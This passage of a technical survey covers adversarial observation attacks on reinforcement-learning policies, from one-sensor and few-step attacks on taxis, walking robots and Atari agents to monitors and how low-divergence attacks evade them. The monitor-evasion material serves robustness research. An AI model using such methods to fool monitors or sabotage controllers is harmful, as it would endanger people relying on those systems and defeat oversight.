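| Taxi drives on forever with its second passenger | "done" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | Fuel | 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The same | Vertical position | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle's horizontal position | 1 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable output | 1 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
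| Bankruptcy of a stock trader | Selling price | 1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Dense FGSM was about twice as effective as the capped attack at causing collisions and blackouts, as expected from first-order gains. The result also fits the kind of failure, since an agent that acts badly in almost any way is likely to hit something eventually.

The endless taxi ride requires more competence, because the taxi has to finish its first job, collect its second passenger and keep refuelling without ever delivering that passenger. Dense FGSM never produced this failure, while changing only the "done" feature produced it with a probability of 0.19. Gross and colleagues conclude that one-feature attacks do better when the failure still requires some correct decisions. The capped attack is weak by the usual measure, but this helps here because most of the policy's behaviour stays intact.

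To compute the last column, the program tries every value of the chosen feature within ε of the true one in each state and collects all the actions the policy would take. With ε = 1, it tries up to three values: the true one, one higher and one lower. The model checker then finds the sequence of choices that makes the failure most likely. This is the decision problem that Russo and Proutiere formulated, restricted to one feature and with the probability of an event in place of the reward. Dense FGSM can slightly exceed the value in this column, as it does for collisions, because it isn't limited to that feature.

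The gap between the capped attack and this best value is often large. By altering the fuel reading, an ideal attacker could always make the taxi run out of fuel with a passenger, but the gradient-guided attack succeeded only a quarter of the time. Overstating the fuel would keep the taxi away from the gas station, but the gradient may point toward understating it at some steps, because that also makes the preferred action less likely. For the selling price, the capped attack reached 0.08, against a best value of 0.81. In these cases, altering the chosen sensor could have done the damage, but the attack sent poorly chosen values.

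The table doesn't show whether choosing a sensor by property impact works better than choosing it by gradient. Testing that would require a capped attack on the feature with the largest gradient magnitude at each step, but Gross and colleagues compared their method only with an attack on every feature.

Some of the printed probabilities without an attack also can't be right. The paper gives 0.2 for a blackout but reports that dense FGSM changes that probability by 0.98, which would take it to 1.18. Subtracting the best possible impact from the highest probability printed for the same case gives a starting value of about 0.02. For collisions, the paper prints 0.1, but the same subtraction gives about 0.01. These look like misplaced decimal points, and the comparison between the attacks doesn't depend on them.

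### A learned mask on walking robots

Choosing one sensor for a whole episode is restrictive when the important sensor changes during the task. STAR, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, trains a network to choose which sensors to attack at each step.

The network outputs a mask M, with a 1 for each reading it considers critical and a 0 for each of the others. The attack then softens the mask:

M_soft = βM + (1 − β)(1 − M).

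If β is 0.75, critical readings get a weight of 0.75 and the rest get 0.25. STAR perturbs each reading by ε times its weight times the sign of the gradient for that reading. It is therefore a dense attack with perturbations of unequal size, not a one-dimension attack, and it stays within an L∞ limit of ε.

STAR doesn't pool the budget either. As the formula stands, no reading changes by the full ε. Suppose the mask marks 10 of 34 readings as critical, with β = 0.75. The total change is 10 × 0.75ε + 24 × 0.25ε = 13.5ε, compared with 34ε for standard FGSM. To first order, STAR therefore raises the one-step loss by less than FGSM does for the same gradient.

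The attacker trains the mask by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the robot's reward as the attacker's reward. Extra terms in the objective penalise randomness in the attack and in the robot's actions. To avoid a gradient of zero, the attacker takes the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the observation.

Zhang and colleagues tested STAR on simulated versions of two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each policy, trained with PPO, reads the robot's height, orientation, speeds, joint angles and joint velocities, and controls 12 joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with large joint forces. The table shows the mean reward per step over 20 episodes and how far it fell from its value without an attack. All the gradient attacks use the sign of the gradient under an L∞ limit.

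| Attack | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | Fall | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | – | 1.141 | – |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 1.5% | 1.128 | 1.1% |
| FGSM | 0.819 | 13.0% | 0.947 | 17.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.701 | 25.5% | 0.804 | 29.5% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 0.674 | 28.4% | 0.782 | 31.5% |
| STAR | 0.622 | 33.9% | 0.714 | 37.4% |

The percentages given here for ANYmal differ from those in the paper. The paper reports that reward falls by 45.4% under STAR, which equals ANYmal's loss of reward divided by Aliengo's unattacked reward. Dividing by ANYmal's own unattacked reward gives 37.4%. The attacks rank in the same order either way.

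STAR did more than twice as much damage as FGSM on both robots. Its lead over the best multi-step attack, DI²-FGSM, was smaller. On Aliengo, that lead was about twice its standard error, so it could partly be luck. On ANYmal, it was about four times its standard error. DI²-FGSM was designed for images, which it resizes and pads before computing the gradient, and the paper doesn't explain how this works on a list of sensor readings.

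Both attacks also slowed the robots. Aliengo's forward speed dropped from 3.78 to 3.27 metres per second under STAR and to 3.60 under FGSM. ANYmal's dropped from 3.97 to 3.05 under STAR and to 3.61 under FGSM. The paper defines the fall rate as falls divided by control steps and gives 0.464% for the unattacked Aliengo, which would mean a fall about every two seconds. The rates are therefore doubtful as counts of falls, although they rank the attacks in the same order as the rewards.

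STAR mostly changed the readings for body orientation and the front legs, in a repeating pattern that may follow the robot's steps. DI²-FGSM spread its changes more evenly. A fixed reward map couldn't reproduce STAR's repeating pattern, because it assigns each sensor one value for the whole episode.

These results are good evidence that training against the return helps. They are weaker evidence that the mask helps, because the paper never tests STAR without it, and the ablation study only varies ε. Some of STAR's advantage over single-step FGSM could also come from taking the gradient at a noisy copy, and ruling this out would require a separate run.

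The theory in the paper doesn't settle the matter, so the case for STAR has to rest on the experiments. Zhang and colleagues present two theorems as conditions for a successful attack. Both depend on a quantity δ, which is each action's probability under attack minus its original probability, summed over all actions. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so δ is always zero. The "necessary" condition then holds for every attack, and the "sufficient" one holds only for attacks that have no effect on the visited states.

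### Screens and sensor values in one observation

Some policies receive both an image and a list of values. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023), the agent commands one side of a simulated battle in the game StarCraft II. Its input is a 256 × 256 map and a vector of 287 values, which include the type, health and position of each unit.

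The attacker used dense FGSM under an L∞ limit, with the agent's preferred output as the label. In most tests, even ε = 0.05 sharply reduced the median reward. At ε = 0.1, a PPO agent sent its troops to parts of the map with no enemy forces. Its aircraft, which it needed to win that scenario, ended with an average of 2% of their health.

Dabholkar and colleagues then altered the map and the vector separately. For ε below 0.5, changing the map alone did about as much damage as changing both, while changing the vector alone did little. The vector seemed to matter more for only one agent, trained with A3C on one scenario, but that agent had learned poorly and the attack rarely changed its actions.

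The vector's 287 values may still be vulnerable. The test applied the same cap to each input, and the map has 65,536 pixels, 228 times as many inputs as the vector. If the average slope were the same in both, the map would contribute 228 times as much to the dense attack's gain. Dabholkar and colleagues didn't test a pooled attack, which could put the whole L1 budget into the vector, or into a single unit's reported position if that value's range allowed it.

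### How units change the choice

The size of a gradient entry depends on the unit of the reading. Suppose the van's distance input runs from 0 to 1 for trips of 0 to 60 miles, and the loss has a slope of −0.60 in distance and 0.90 in battery charge. Both one-dimension attacks choose the battery. If the designer had scaled the distance to a maximum of 120 miles and adjusted the network to respond to every real trip as before, the slope in distance would be −1.20, because each unit would represent twice as many miles. Both attacks would then choose the distance.

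The same ε also corresponds to a larger change in physical units after the rescaling. At ε = 0.02, the capped attack could shift the reported distance by 2.4 miles instead of 1.2, and the pooled attack by 16.8 miles instead of 8.4. The choice of scale therefore helps determine how large an error the attacker may introduce in each sensor.

Images mostly avoid this problem because every pixel has the same scale, but sensor readings rarely share one. In the taxi environment, a change of 1 moves the reported position by one cell but the reported fuel by a tenth of a tank. If "done" is a yes-or-no flag, as its name suggests, a change of 1 reverses it or pushes it outside its range.

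The walking robots' readings are in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. If the policy receives them in these units, ε = 0.1 allows the attack to change ANYmal's height reading by 10 centimetres and a joint angle reading by 5.7 degrees, but its forward speed reading by only about 2.5% of the normal speed. The units could therefore partly explain why STAR tends to choose orientation and leg readings.

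Scaling each reading by its range, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the units, but the range still depends on the longest trip or the fullest tank the designer had in mind, as the distance example shows. Dividing by how much each reading varied in training has a similar problem, because a reading that hardly varied would get a very small real-world cap even if an attacker could falsify it easily.

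A better solution is to give each sensor its own cap, εᵢ, in its own units. The cap could be the sensor's normal error or the largest change a monitor would allow. The dense attack then changes every reading by εᵢ·sign(gᵢ). The capped one-dimension attack changes only the reading with the largest product εᵢ|gᵢ|, instead of the one with the largest slope. If the battery's cap is 0.01 and the distance's cap is 0.02 on the original scale, the products are 0.009 and 0.012, so the attacker chooses the distance. Changing the unit from miles to kilometres multiplies the cap by 1.6 and divides the slope by 1.6, so the product and the choice stay the same.

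The pooled attack can use the same caps if the attacker limits the sum of |ηᵢ|/εᵢ to d. It then picks the same reading as the capped attack and changes it by dεᵢ. In the example, the reported distance would be off by 0.14 of its range, or 8.4 miles.

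## Attacking only some time steps

Most of the attacks described so far alter the observation at every time step. An attacker may want to alter only a few observations, because each alteration takes some computation and gives a monitor another chance to detect the attack.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this as an optimisation problem. Let bₜ be 1 if the attacker alters the observation at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the steps and the perturbations to minimise the expected return when the policy receives

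sₜ + bₜηₜ, with b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

where L is the length of the episode and Γ is a much smaller number. There are 2^L ways to choose the steps, so Lin and colleagues replaced the exact problem with a simple rule that decides at each step whether to attack.

Each perturbation still has its own limit, so the attacker can't save unused change from one step for a larger change at another. Attacking only some steps therefore resembles the one-dimension attack with a per-dimension cap, not the pooled version. The best attack on a few steps can't do more damage than the best attack on all of them, because an attacker who may alter every step can also leave some alone. But FGSM at every step isn't the best attack, so a well-timed attack on fewer steps can sometimes match FGSM at every step.

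### Three rules for choosing the steps

The rule of Lin and colleagues, the strategically timed attack, compares the policy's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

The attacker attacks when c(s) is at least a threshold β. For a DQN, the probabilities come from a softmax of the Q-values with a temperature of 1. In an example from Pong, the gap is large at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle. A perturbation at that step makes the policy move the paddle the wrong way and miss the ball. At step 25 the ball is far away, the gap is small, and a perturbation has no effect on the score.

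Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C policies on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of FGSM. It searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen output, here the least preferred action. They didn't test attacking a random 25% of the steps, so the result doesn't show whether good timing mattered or whether any 25% would have lowered the reward as much.

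Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, did use FGSM, against an A3C policy playing Pong. Their rule uses the critic's estimate V(s) of the return from the current state, computed on the true image:

attack if V(s) > 1.4.

The reasoning is that the policy is then close to scoring. This rule altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode.

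Some of that advantage may come from how the frames were grouped. The critic's estimate usually changes gradually, so the frames above the threshold probably came in runs, while the fixed schedule left nine clean frames after each altered one. A paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can often still reach the ball. A fairer comparison would attack runs of the same length at random times.

Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for each frame. It saves computation but still alters every frame. Their text gives ε = 0.001 for these timing tests, but their graph headings give 0.005.

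A separate test on every frame compared FGSM with random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. The noise had little effect on the score when β was 0.02 or less, but severely lowered it when β was 0.05 or more. FGSM succeeded with much smaller perturbations; the two values of ε tested were 0.001 and 0.005. The random noise only brightens the image, so it combines a random pattern with an overall increase in brightness.

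Qu and colleagues, whose one-pixel attack finds its pixel by search, chose frames by the entropy of the action probabilities. With m actions, the normalised entropy is

ζ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m.

The normalized entropy ζ of the policy's action distribution is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the policy is nearly certain of one. The attacker alters a frame only if ζ is below a threshold ζ*. On Pong, the low-entropy frames were again those with the ball near the paddle.

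In the best-known result, changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut a DQN policy's Breakout score from 224 to 13.7. Qu and colleagues report that a game lasts 535 frames on average, so the attack changed about 1% of them. A PPO policy's score also fell sharply, but that attack changed 27 frames.

The same threshold can select very different numbers of frames for different policies. On Pong and Seaquest, with four pixels changed per frame, the DQN policies' scores stayed fairly stable until ζ* was close to 1, while the PPO policies' scores were much more sensitive to the threshold. Qu and colleagues think this is because fewer of the DQN policies' frames had entropy below a given threshold. Because of the softmax, a DQN trained with larger rewards would also have lower entropy, so more of its frames would be attacked even if it played identically.

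### Why a few steps can be enough

The player has five lives in Breakout and loses one with each missed ball. An attacker who causes five misses ends the game, and six altered frames are slightly more than one per life. The policy can't regain a lost life, even if it plays perfectly on all the other frames.

Lost lives also complicate the percentages. In all six games Qu and colleagues tested, episodes became shorter as they attacked more frames. They don't specify whether 535 frames is the length of a normal game or an attacked one. If it is the latter, the six frames are an even smaller share of a normal game. When an attack can end the episode, counts of attacked steps are easier to interpret than shares.

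Errors can also build up without an immediate loss. A wrong steering angle moves a car towards the edge of the road, where the next mistake is more dangerous. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a policy in the driving simulator TORCS. They measured the effect three steps after each attack began, because a bad steering action usually takes a couple of steps to show. One wrong action at the right moment was enough to crash the car. Wu and colleagues point out that such delays make an attack's effectiveness harder to evaluate.

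An error can also persist through a policy's memory. Dreamer agents learn a model of how their environment changes and choose actions using a running summary of past observations. A false image can corrupt this summary, and the agent may then act badly even when later images are correct.

### When the controller recovers

*ARB4WM* tested how long such effects last by attacking four Dreamer agents on fixed schedules. The table covers two of the agents on four simulated control tasks. Each figure is the area under the curve of return against ε, for ε from 0 to 0.12, averaged over five gradient attacks with different losses. The highest possible score is 1.

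| Frames attacked | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.953 | 0.928 |

The attack does much less damage when several clean frames separate the attacked ones. Random noise on every sixth frame left R2-Dreamer at 0.962, which is probably close to its score without an attack. Relative to that baseline, attacking every frame lowers the score by 0.45, and attacking every second frame lowers it by half as much. Attacking every fourth frame lowers it by only 0.03, about a sixteenth of the drop from attacking every frame. Three clean frames in a row are apparently enough for the agent to recover most of the time.

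Attacks on the first half of the episode did more damage than attacks on the second half. *ARB4WM* attributes this to errors stored in the agent's memory, but a policy without memory could show the same pattern. An early attack can leave a robot in a bad position, so it keeps losing reward while it recovers after the attack stops. An attack on the second half can't affect rewards already earned. Resetting the agent's memory at the halfway point, using only clean images, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

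These schedules are fixed in advance, so they don't show how effective an attack on a quarter of the frames could be if the attacker chose those frames well. Timing makes some difference even when the number of attacked frames is the same. Among the three schedules that alter half the frames, Dreamer-InfoNCE's figure ranges from 0.637 to 0.765.

### Confidence is not the same as importance

If the policy runs undisturbed afterwards, an attack that changes its action from a* to a′ at one step costs an expected

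Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′).

This difference is how much the step matters to the attacker. The preference gap and the entropy measure the policy's confidence, which may not match the step's importance even when a DQN's Q-values are exactly right.

Suppose the van's controller has these Q-values for its five actions at two moments of a trip:

| Moment | Q-values | Cost of the worst action | Preference gap | Normalised entropy |
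|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| B | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

At moment A, four settings are equally good and the fifth is disastrous. The controller spreads its probability about evenly across the four good ones. At moment B, it gives one setting a much higher probability than the rest, but a mistake does only a fifth as much harm. A preference threshold of 0.5 would select B and skip A, and so would an entropy threshold of 0.8.

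Duplicate actions create a similar problem. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three different effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. A policy that puts all its probability on moving up may split it equally between two actions that do so. Its preference gap is then only 0.5 and its entropy 0.39, even though it is certain to move up. An attack that only makes the top action less likely could also switch the policy to the duplicate, with no effect on the game.

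An actor-critic policy's action probabilities don't measure how much the choice of action matters. If the same choice comes up often enough in training, the policy can become almost certain of an action that is only slightly better than the others.

The value estimate has a different weakness, which is that it predicts how much reward will follow but doesn't measure how much of that reward depends on the next action. When the van's battery is nearly empty, the expected return is low, but the next change of setting may be crucial. A rule that attacks only when the value estimate is above a threshold would skip that moment.

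Sun and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to when to attack in TORCS. The preference gap was largest on a straight stretch, from step 65 to step 95, where the policy could collect a lot of reward by driving fast. Their measure of danger peaked near a corner, from step 105 to step 135, where the car was less stable. An attacker using the preference gap had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps to do as much damage as an attack on one step chosen by predicted danger. On Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times, so confidence was a better guide there.

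### Predicting or learning the right moment

Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and used it to find the dangerous moments. At each step, the attacker simulates the possible wrong actions, compares the predicted outcomes with what would happen without an attack, and attacks only if the difference exceeds a threshold. In TORCS, the attacker tries 200 steering angles and predicts how far each would move the car from the centre of the road three steps later. The predictions identified dangerous moments with 81.5% accuracy.

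This method requires a definition of danger for each task. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, as Russo and Proutiere had done. At each step, this attacker decides whether to attack and which action to induce. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed. The Atari counts are per ball or life, so they aren't comparable with Qu and colleagues' six frames per game.

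| Task | Predicted danger | Learned attacker | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |

The results on the robot tasks fit the explanation based on irreversible failures. In the standard versions of these tasks, a fall ends the episode for Hopper, Inverted Pendulum and Walker2d, but HalfCheetah can keep running after a stumble. Disrupting HalfCheetah also required attacking the most time steps.

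These counts depend on the attacker being able to force any chosen action. Sun and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they say has a 100% success rate, and gave no limit on the size of the change. A single FGSM step at a small ε often fails to produce a particular action, and one such failure would defeat an attack limited to a single time step.

Most recent work still predicts or learns when to attack. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attacked driving policies under two limits, an L∞ cap on each perturbation and a maximum number of attacked steps. They argue that useful moments to attack, such as the few seconds when a car crosses an intersection, are rare and depend on the situation. A learning attacker with only a few strikes per episode seldom succeeds by chance, so it has few successes to learn from. Their attacker therefore starts by imitating successful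 attacks from several traffic scenarios and relies less on these examples as it improves. They report more collisions and more stable training than with earlier methods.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses when to attack several policies that act in the same environment. For each of the next 20 steps, it predicts how much an attack starting there would lower the Q-value over the attack's whole duration, and it is more likely to start the attack where the predicted drop is larger. The predicted drop reflects a step's importance much more closely than the policy's confidence does, but calculating the drop exactly would require running the attack from every step.

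*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises gradient methods such as FGSM for considering only the current step. Its attacker generates perturbations that are correlated over time, accounting for how successive perturbations combine as well as how harmful each one is.

### Few steps and few inputs together

Qu and colleagues came closest to measuring the effects of sparsity in both pixels and frames. They varied the number of pixels from one to ten with the entropy threshold fixed at its average, then varied the threshold while attacking four pixels. For Breakout, they also varied the number of attacked frames while attacking one pixel. They didn't test every combination or compare against a dense attack on the same frames. None of the other attacks described here varies both. STAR, the attack by Zhang and colleagues that uses a learned mask, changes which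 sensors it perturbs from step to step but has no rule for skipping steps.

The Breakout attack is very sparse by either measure. It changes one pixel in each of six observations, which alters between 6 and 24 input values over the whole game, depending on whether the pixel changes in one or all four of the stacked images. Dense FGSM on 535 observations would alter about 15 million. But the pixel could take any brightness, so the attack is neither the capped one-dimension attack nor the pooled one.

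Separate results for pixels and frames can't simply be combined, because confidence rules often select the moments when the action is hardest to change. Suppose the van's invented gradient from earlier describes how fast the second-best Q-value gains on the best one. At ε = 0.02, the capped attack closes a gap of up to 0.018, the dense attack 0.047 and the pooled attack 0.126. If a confidence rule selects only steps with a gap of 0.1, the pooled attack can still change the action, but the capped and dense attacks fail at every selected step. A capped attacker would do better to attack when the policy is less confident, provided that a mistake then still does serious harm.

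## What a monitor can see: strength against detectability

Wang and colleagues expected the pooled one-dimension attack on their van to be much easier to detect than FGSM, but they never ran a detector. Whether they were right depends on the monitor, the person or program that checks the observations. A monitor that raised an alarm at every step would catch every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal observations that trigger an alarm.

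Four kinds of monitor matter here:

- A human viewer watches the images or a chart of the readings.
- A range or rate check tests each sensor separately, for values that are out of bounds or change too fast.
- A summed statistic adds up the deviations of all the sensors, so that many small ones can trigger an alarm together.
- A prediction check forecasts each observation from earlier ones and compares the forecast with what arrives.

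On an Atari screen at ε = 0.001, a human viewer can't see the dense attack or a capped change to one pixel, but can see the pooled attack. The other three monitors are easier to compare with numbers.

### Seven noisy sensors

Suppose each of the van's seven readings has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the monitor has each reading's noise-free value. With ε = 0.02, the dense attack shifts every reading by one standard deviation. The pooled attack shifts a single reading by seven standard deviations, and the capped attack shifts a single reading by one standard deviation.

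Each monitor is set to give a false alarm on 1% of normal steps. The sensor-by-sensor check then raises an alarm if any reading is more than 3.19 standard deviations from its expected value. The summed statistic adds the squares of all seven deviations, measured in standard deviations. It averages 7 on normal steps and raises an alarm above 18.5. An attack raises the average by the sum of the squared shifts it makes to the readings, in the same units.

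| Attack | Sum of squared shifts | Sensor-by-sensor check | Summed statistic | Test that knows the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| Pooled budget | 49 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Per-dimension cap | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9% |

Each percentage is the chance of an alarm at a single attacked step. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes the monitor tests for the exact perturbation used. A monitor with a copy of the policy might get fairly close to this limit for FGSM, since it could compute the gradient's signs itself.

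A false alarm rate of 1% per step is too high for most uses, because a trip with 100 steps would have at least one false alarm 63% of the time. If the sensor-by-sensor check allows only one false alarm in 100,000 steps, it still catches 98.5% of the pooled changes but only 0.05% of the dense ones.

A real monitor has to predict the noise-free readings. If its prediction errors are as large as the sensor noise and independent of it, the sensor-by-sensor check at a 1% false alarm rate catches 96% of the pooled changes and 4.5% of the dense ones. The same figures apply to a rate check at the first attacked step if the true readings stay constant, because the difference between two readings contains the noise of both. If the attacker then keeps the same offset, the rate check has no further jump to detect. A monitor that bases its predictions on altered readings can also miss the attack, because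 its forecast includes the offset.

A range check is much weaker because it catches the pooled attack only if the altered reading falls outside its permitted range. A battery reading raised from 0.50 to 0.64 would pass.

### Equal length instead of equal ε

The pooled attack is easy to detect in this example mainly because it is large. Its Euclidean length is 0.14, compared with 0.053 for the dense attack. For a fairer comparison, the next table uses three perturbations of the same length, 0.053, and the invented gradient from earlier. The one-dimension version changes the battery reading by 0.053, more than the cap of 0.02 but less than the pooled budget of 0.14.

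| Perturbation | Gain | Gain per unit of length | Sensor-by-sensor check | Summed statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient, all readings | 0.047 | 0.89 | 10% | 22% |
| Battery reading only | 0.048 | 0.90 | 30% | 22% |
| Along the gradient itself | 0.062 | 1.18 | 17% | 22% |

The summed statistic detects all three attacks equally often because, with equal noise in every dimension, its detection rate depends only on the perturbation's length. Neither the sign attack nor the one-dimension attack is the best choice against this monitor, since the gradient direction raises the loss by about a third more for the same risk of detection. As with the L2 limit, the gradient direction is the best choice for any gradient, apart from ties.

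The sign attack and the one-dimension attack have nearly equal gain per unit of perturbation length here because of the particular gradient. With d inputs, the one-dimension attack has the higher gain if the steepest input accounts for more than 1/√d of the summed absolute slopes. For seven inputs, that threshold is 37.8%, and the battery accounts for 38.3%. For an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, the threshold is only 0.6%.

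The sensor-by-sensor check ranks the attacks differently. It catches the battery-only change three times as often as the sign attack, because the sign attack spreads a change of the same length over seven readings, which keeps each one well below the alarm threshold.

### Unequal noise and repeated attacks

Real sensors are rarely equally noisy. If sensor i has noise σᵢ, a monitor that allows for this measures each shift as ηᵢ/σᵢ, and the sum of squared shifts becomes

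λ = Σ (ηᵢ/σᵢ)².

For a given λ, the best single reading to attack is then the one with the largest σᵢ|gᵢ|. Suppose the noise in the first GPS coordinate is 0.10 and the other sensors stay at 0.02. The product is 0.020 for that coordinate and 0.018 for the battery, so the GPS coordinate is the better target even though the policy is much less sensitive to it than to the battery.

Putting the whole L1 budget into that GPS coordinate shifts it by only 1.4 standard deviations. The sensor-by-sensor check catches this pooled change 4.5% of the time and the dense attack 8.5% of the time. The pooled change is also weaker in this case, with a gain of 0.028 compared with 0.047 for the dense attack.

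A precise sensor makes the attack easier to detect. If the battery noise has a standard deviation of only 0.005, even the capped change of 0.02 is four standard deviations, and the sensor-by-sensor check catches it 79% of the time.

Repeating an attack gives the monitor more evidence. If the noise is equal and independent at every step, the squared shifts add up. Seven steps of the dense attack or 49 steps of the capped attack produce the same total as one step of the pooled attack.

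How much a monitor gains from watching many steps depends on how it combines them. If the capped attack raises the same reading at all 49 steps, that sensor's average deviation is seven times the standard deviation of that average, which is almost impossible to miss. A test that sums the squared deviations of all seven sensors over the same 49 steps catches the attack only about 30% of the time, because the sum also includes a lot of noise. But averaging works badly if the attacked reading or the sign of the change keeps switching, as may happen when the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step.

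### Detectability over a whole episode

A general definition of detectability shouldn't depend on Gaussian noise or on a particular test. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define it by comparing two probability distributions over everything the policy observes and does in an episode. One distribution is for normal episodes, ρ, and the other is for attacked episodes, ρ′. The measure is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

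KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) = E[log ρ(τ) − log ρ′(τ)],

where τ is an episode's record of observations and actions and the average is over normal episodes. If the divergence is zero, the two kinds of episode look the same statistically, so no test based on these records can do better than guessing. This can happen even when the individual changes are large, which is why a limit on ε doesn't by itself limit detectability.

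In the seven-sensor example, the divergence for one step is λ/2, which is 3.5 for the dense attack, 24.5 for the pooled attack and 0.5 for the capped attack. The divergence sets an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the limit for the capped attack is about 42%, but the best test detects only 9%, so the limit can be well above the achievable rate.

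Keeping the divergence low limits how far an attacker can lower the expected return. In a one-step example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, an unrestricted attack lowered it from 1 to 0 but changed how often each observation appeared. An attack that kept those frequencies the same lowered it only to 1/6.

They also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, including CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. Their detector learned how normal episodes develop and kept a running total of anomaly scores, with a threshold set for a 3% false alarm rate. It caught nearly 100% of conventional attacks at an L2 limit of 0.2, but rarely flagged attacks designed to keep the divergence low.

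A study with ten people gave similar results. They watched videos of CartPole and a swinging pendulum and identified the conventional attacks with high accuracy. Their answers did not differ significantly between normal videos and videos of low-divergence attacks, but with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Franzmeyer and colleagues combined strength and detectability in one score by counting an attack's effect as zero in every episode the detector flagged. Conventional attacks did more damage before this adjustment, but their adjusted scores were close to zero. In the seven-sensor example, with the summed statistic as the monitor, the same rule multiplies each attack's first-order gain by the chance of no alarm. The dense attack then scores 0.037, the capped attack 0.018 and the pooled attack less than 0.001. The gradient direction, scaled to the dense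 attack's length, scores 0.049. These scores cover a single step and assume that an alarm prevents all the harm.

### Feature squeezing

Wu and colleagues list detection among the main families of defence for policies, but one of the clearest comparisons of dense and sparse attacks comes from image classifiers. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced a monitor that runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies. One copy has fewer brightness or colour levels. In another, a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. The monitor raises an alarm if the classifier's probabilities change too much between the original and any copy.

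The table gives detection rates for attacks that fooled the classifier. CW₀ is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes few pixels, and JSMA is the saliency-map attack described earlier. Both may change several pixels by large amounts, so neither is exactly a one-dimension attack, but they resemble the pooled version more than the capped one.

| Images | False alarms | FGSM | CW₀ | JSMA |
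|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.0% | 100% | 91–94% | 100% |
| Small colour photographs | 4.9% | 21% | 98–100% | 84–88% |
| Larger photographs | 8.3% | 43% | 98–100% | – |

On photographs, the monitor detected nearly all the CW₀ attacks but missed most of the FGSM ones. A median filter removes isolated extreme pixels more effectively than it removes a dense pattern. On digits, rounding every pixel to black or white undoes most of FGSM's changes, because the original pixels are close to black or white.

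The match between the filter and the shape of the perturbation seems to matter more for detection than the perturbation's size. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM was hard to detect on photographs because its perturbations were larger than those of more advanced attacks. Size can't be the whole explanation, because on the small photographs the CW₀ perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.1 to 2.5, compared with 0.86 for FGSM, and the monitor still caught almost all of them. Each detection rate comes from only about 50 images, but the gap between the two attacks is too large to be due to chance.

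The false alarm rates would be a problem for a policy. At 15 decisions per second, a rate of 5% means a false alarm about every 1.3 seconds. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1.3% on the small photographs, detection across all their attacks fell from 85% to 62%. On the digits, lowering it from 4.0% to 0.4% reduced detection from 98% to 79%.

A median filter may also remove small objects that matter to the policy, such as the ball in Pong. This would change the policy's action probabilities on a normal frame and cause a false alarm.

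These rates are for attackers who didn't know about the monitor. On the digits, an attack designed to avoid the monitor succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on the change to each pixel, but only 1% of the time with a limit of 0.3. A later paper, *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), cites work showing that feature squeezing and similar image detectors aren't robust to attackers who adapt to them.

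### Comparing observed and predicted frames

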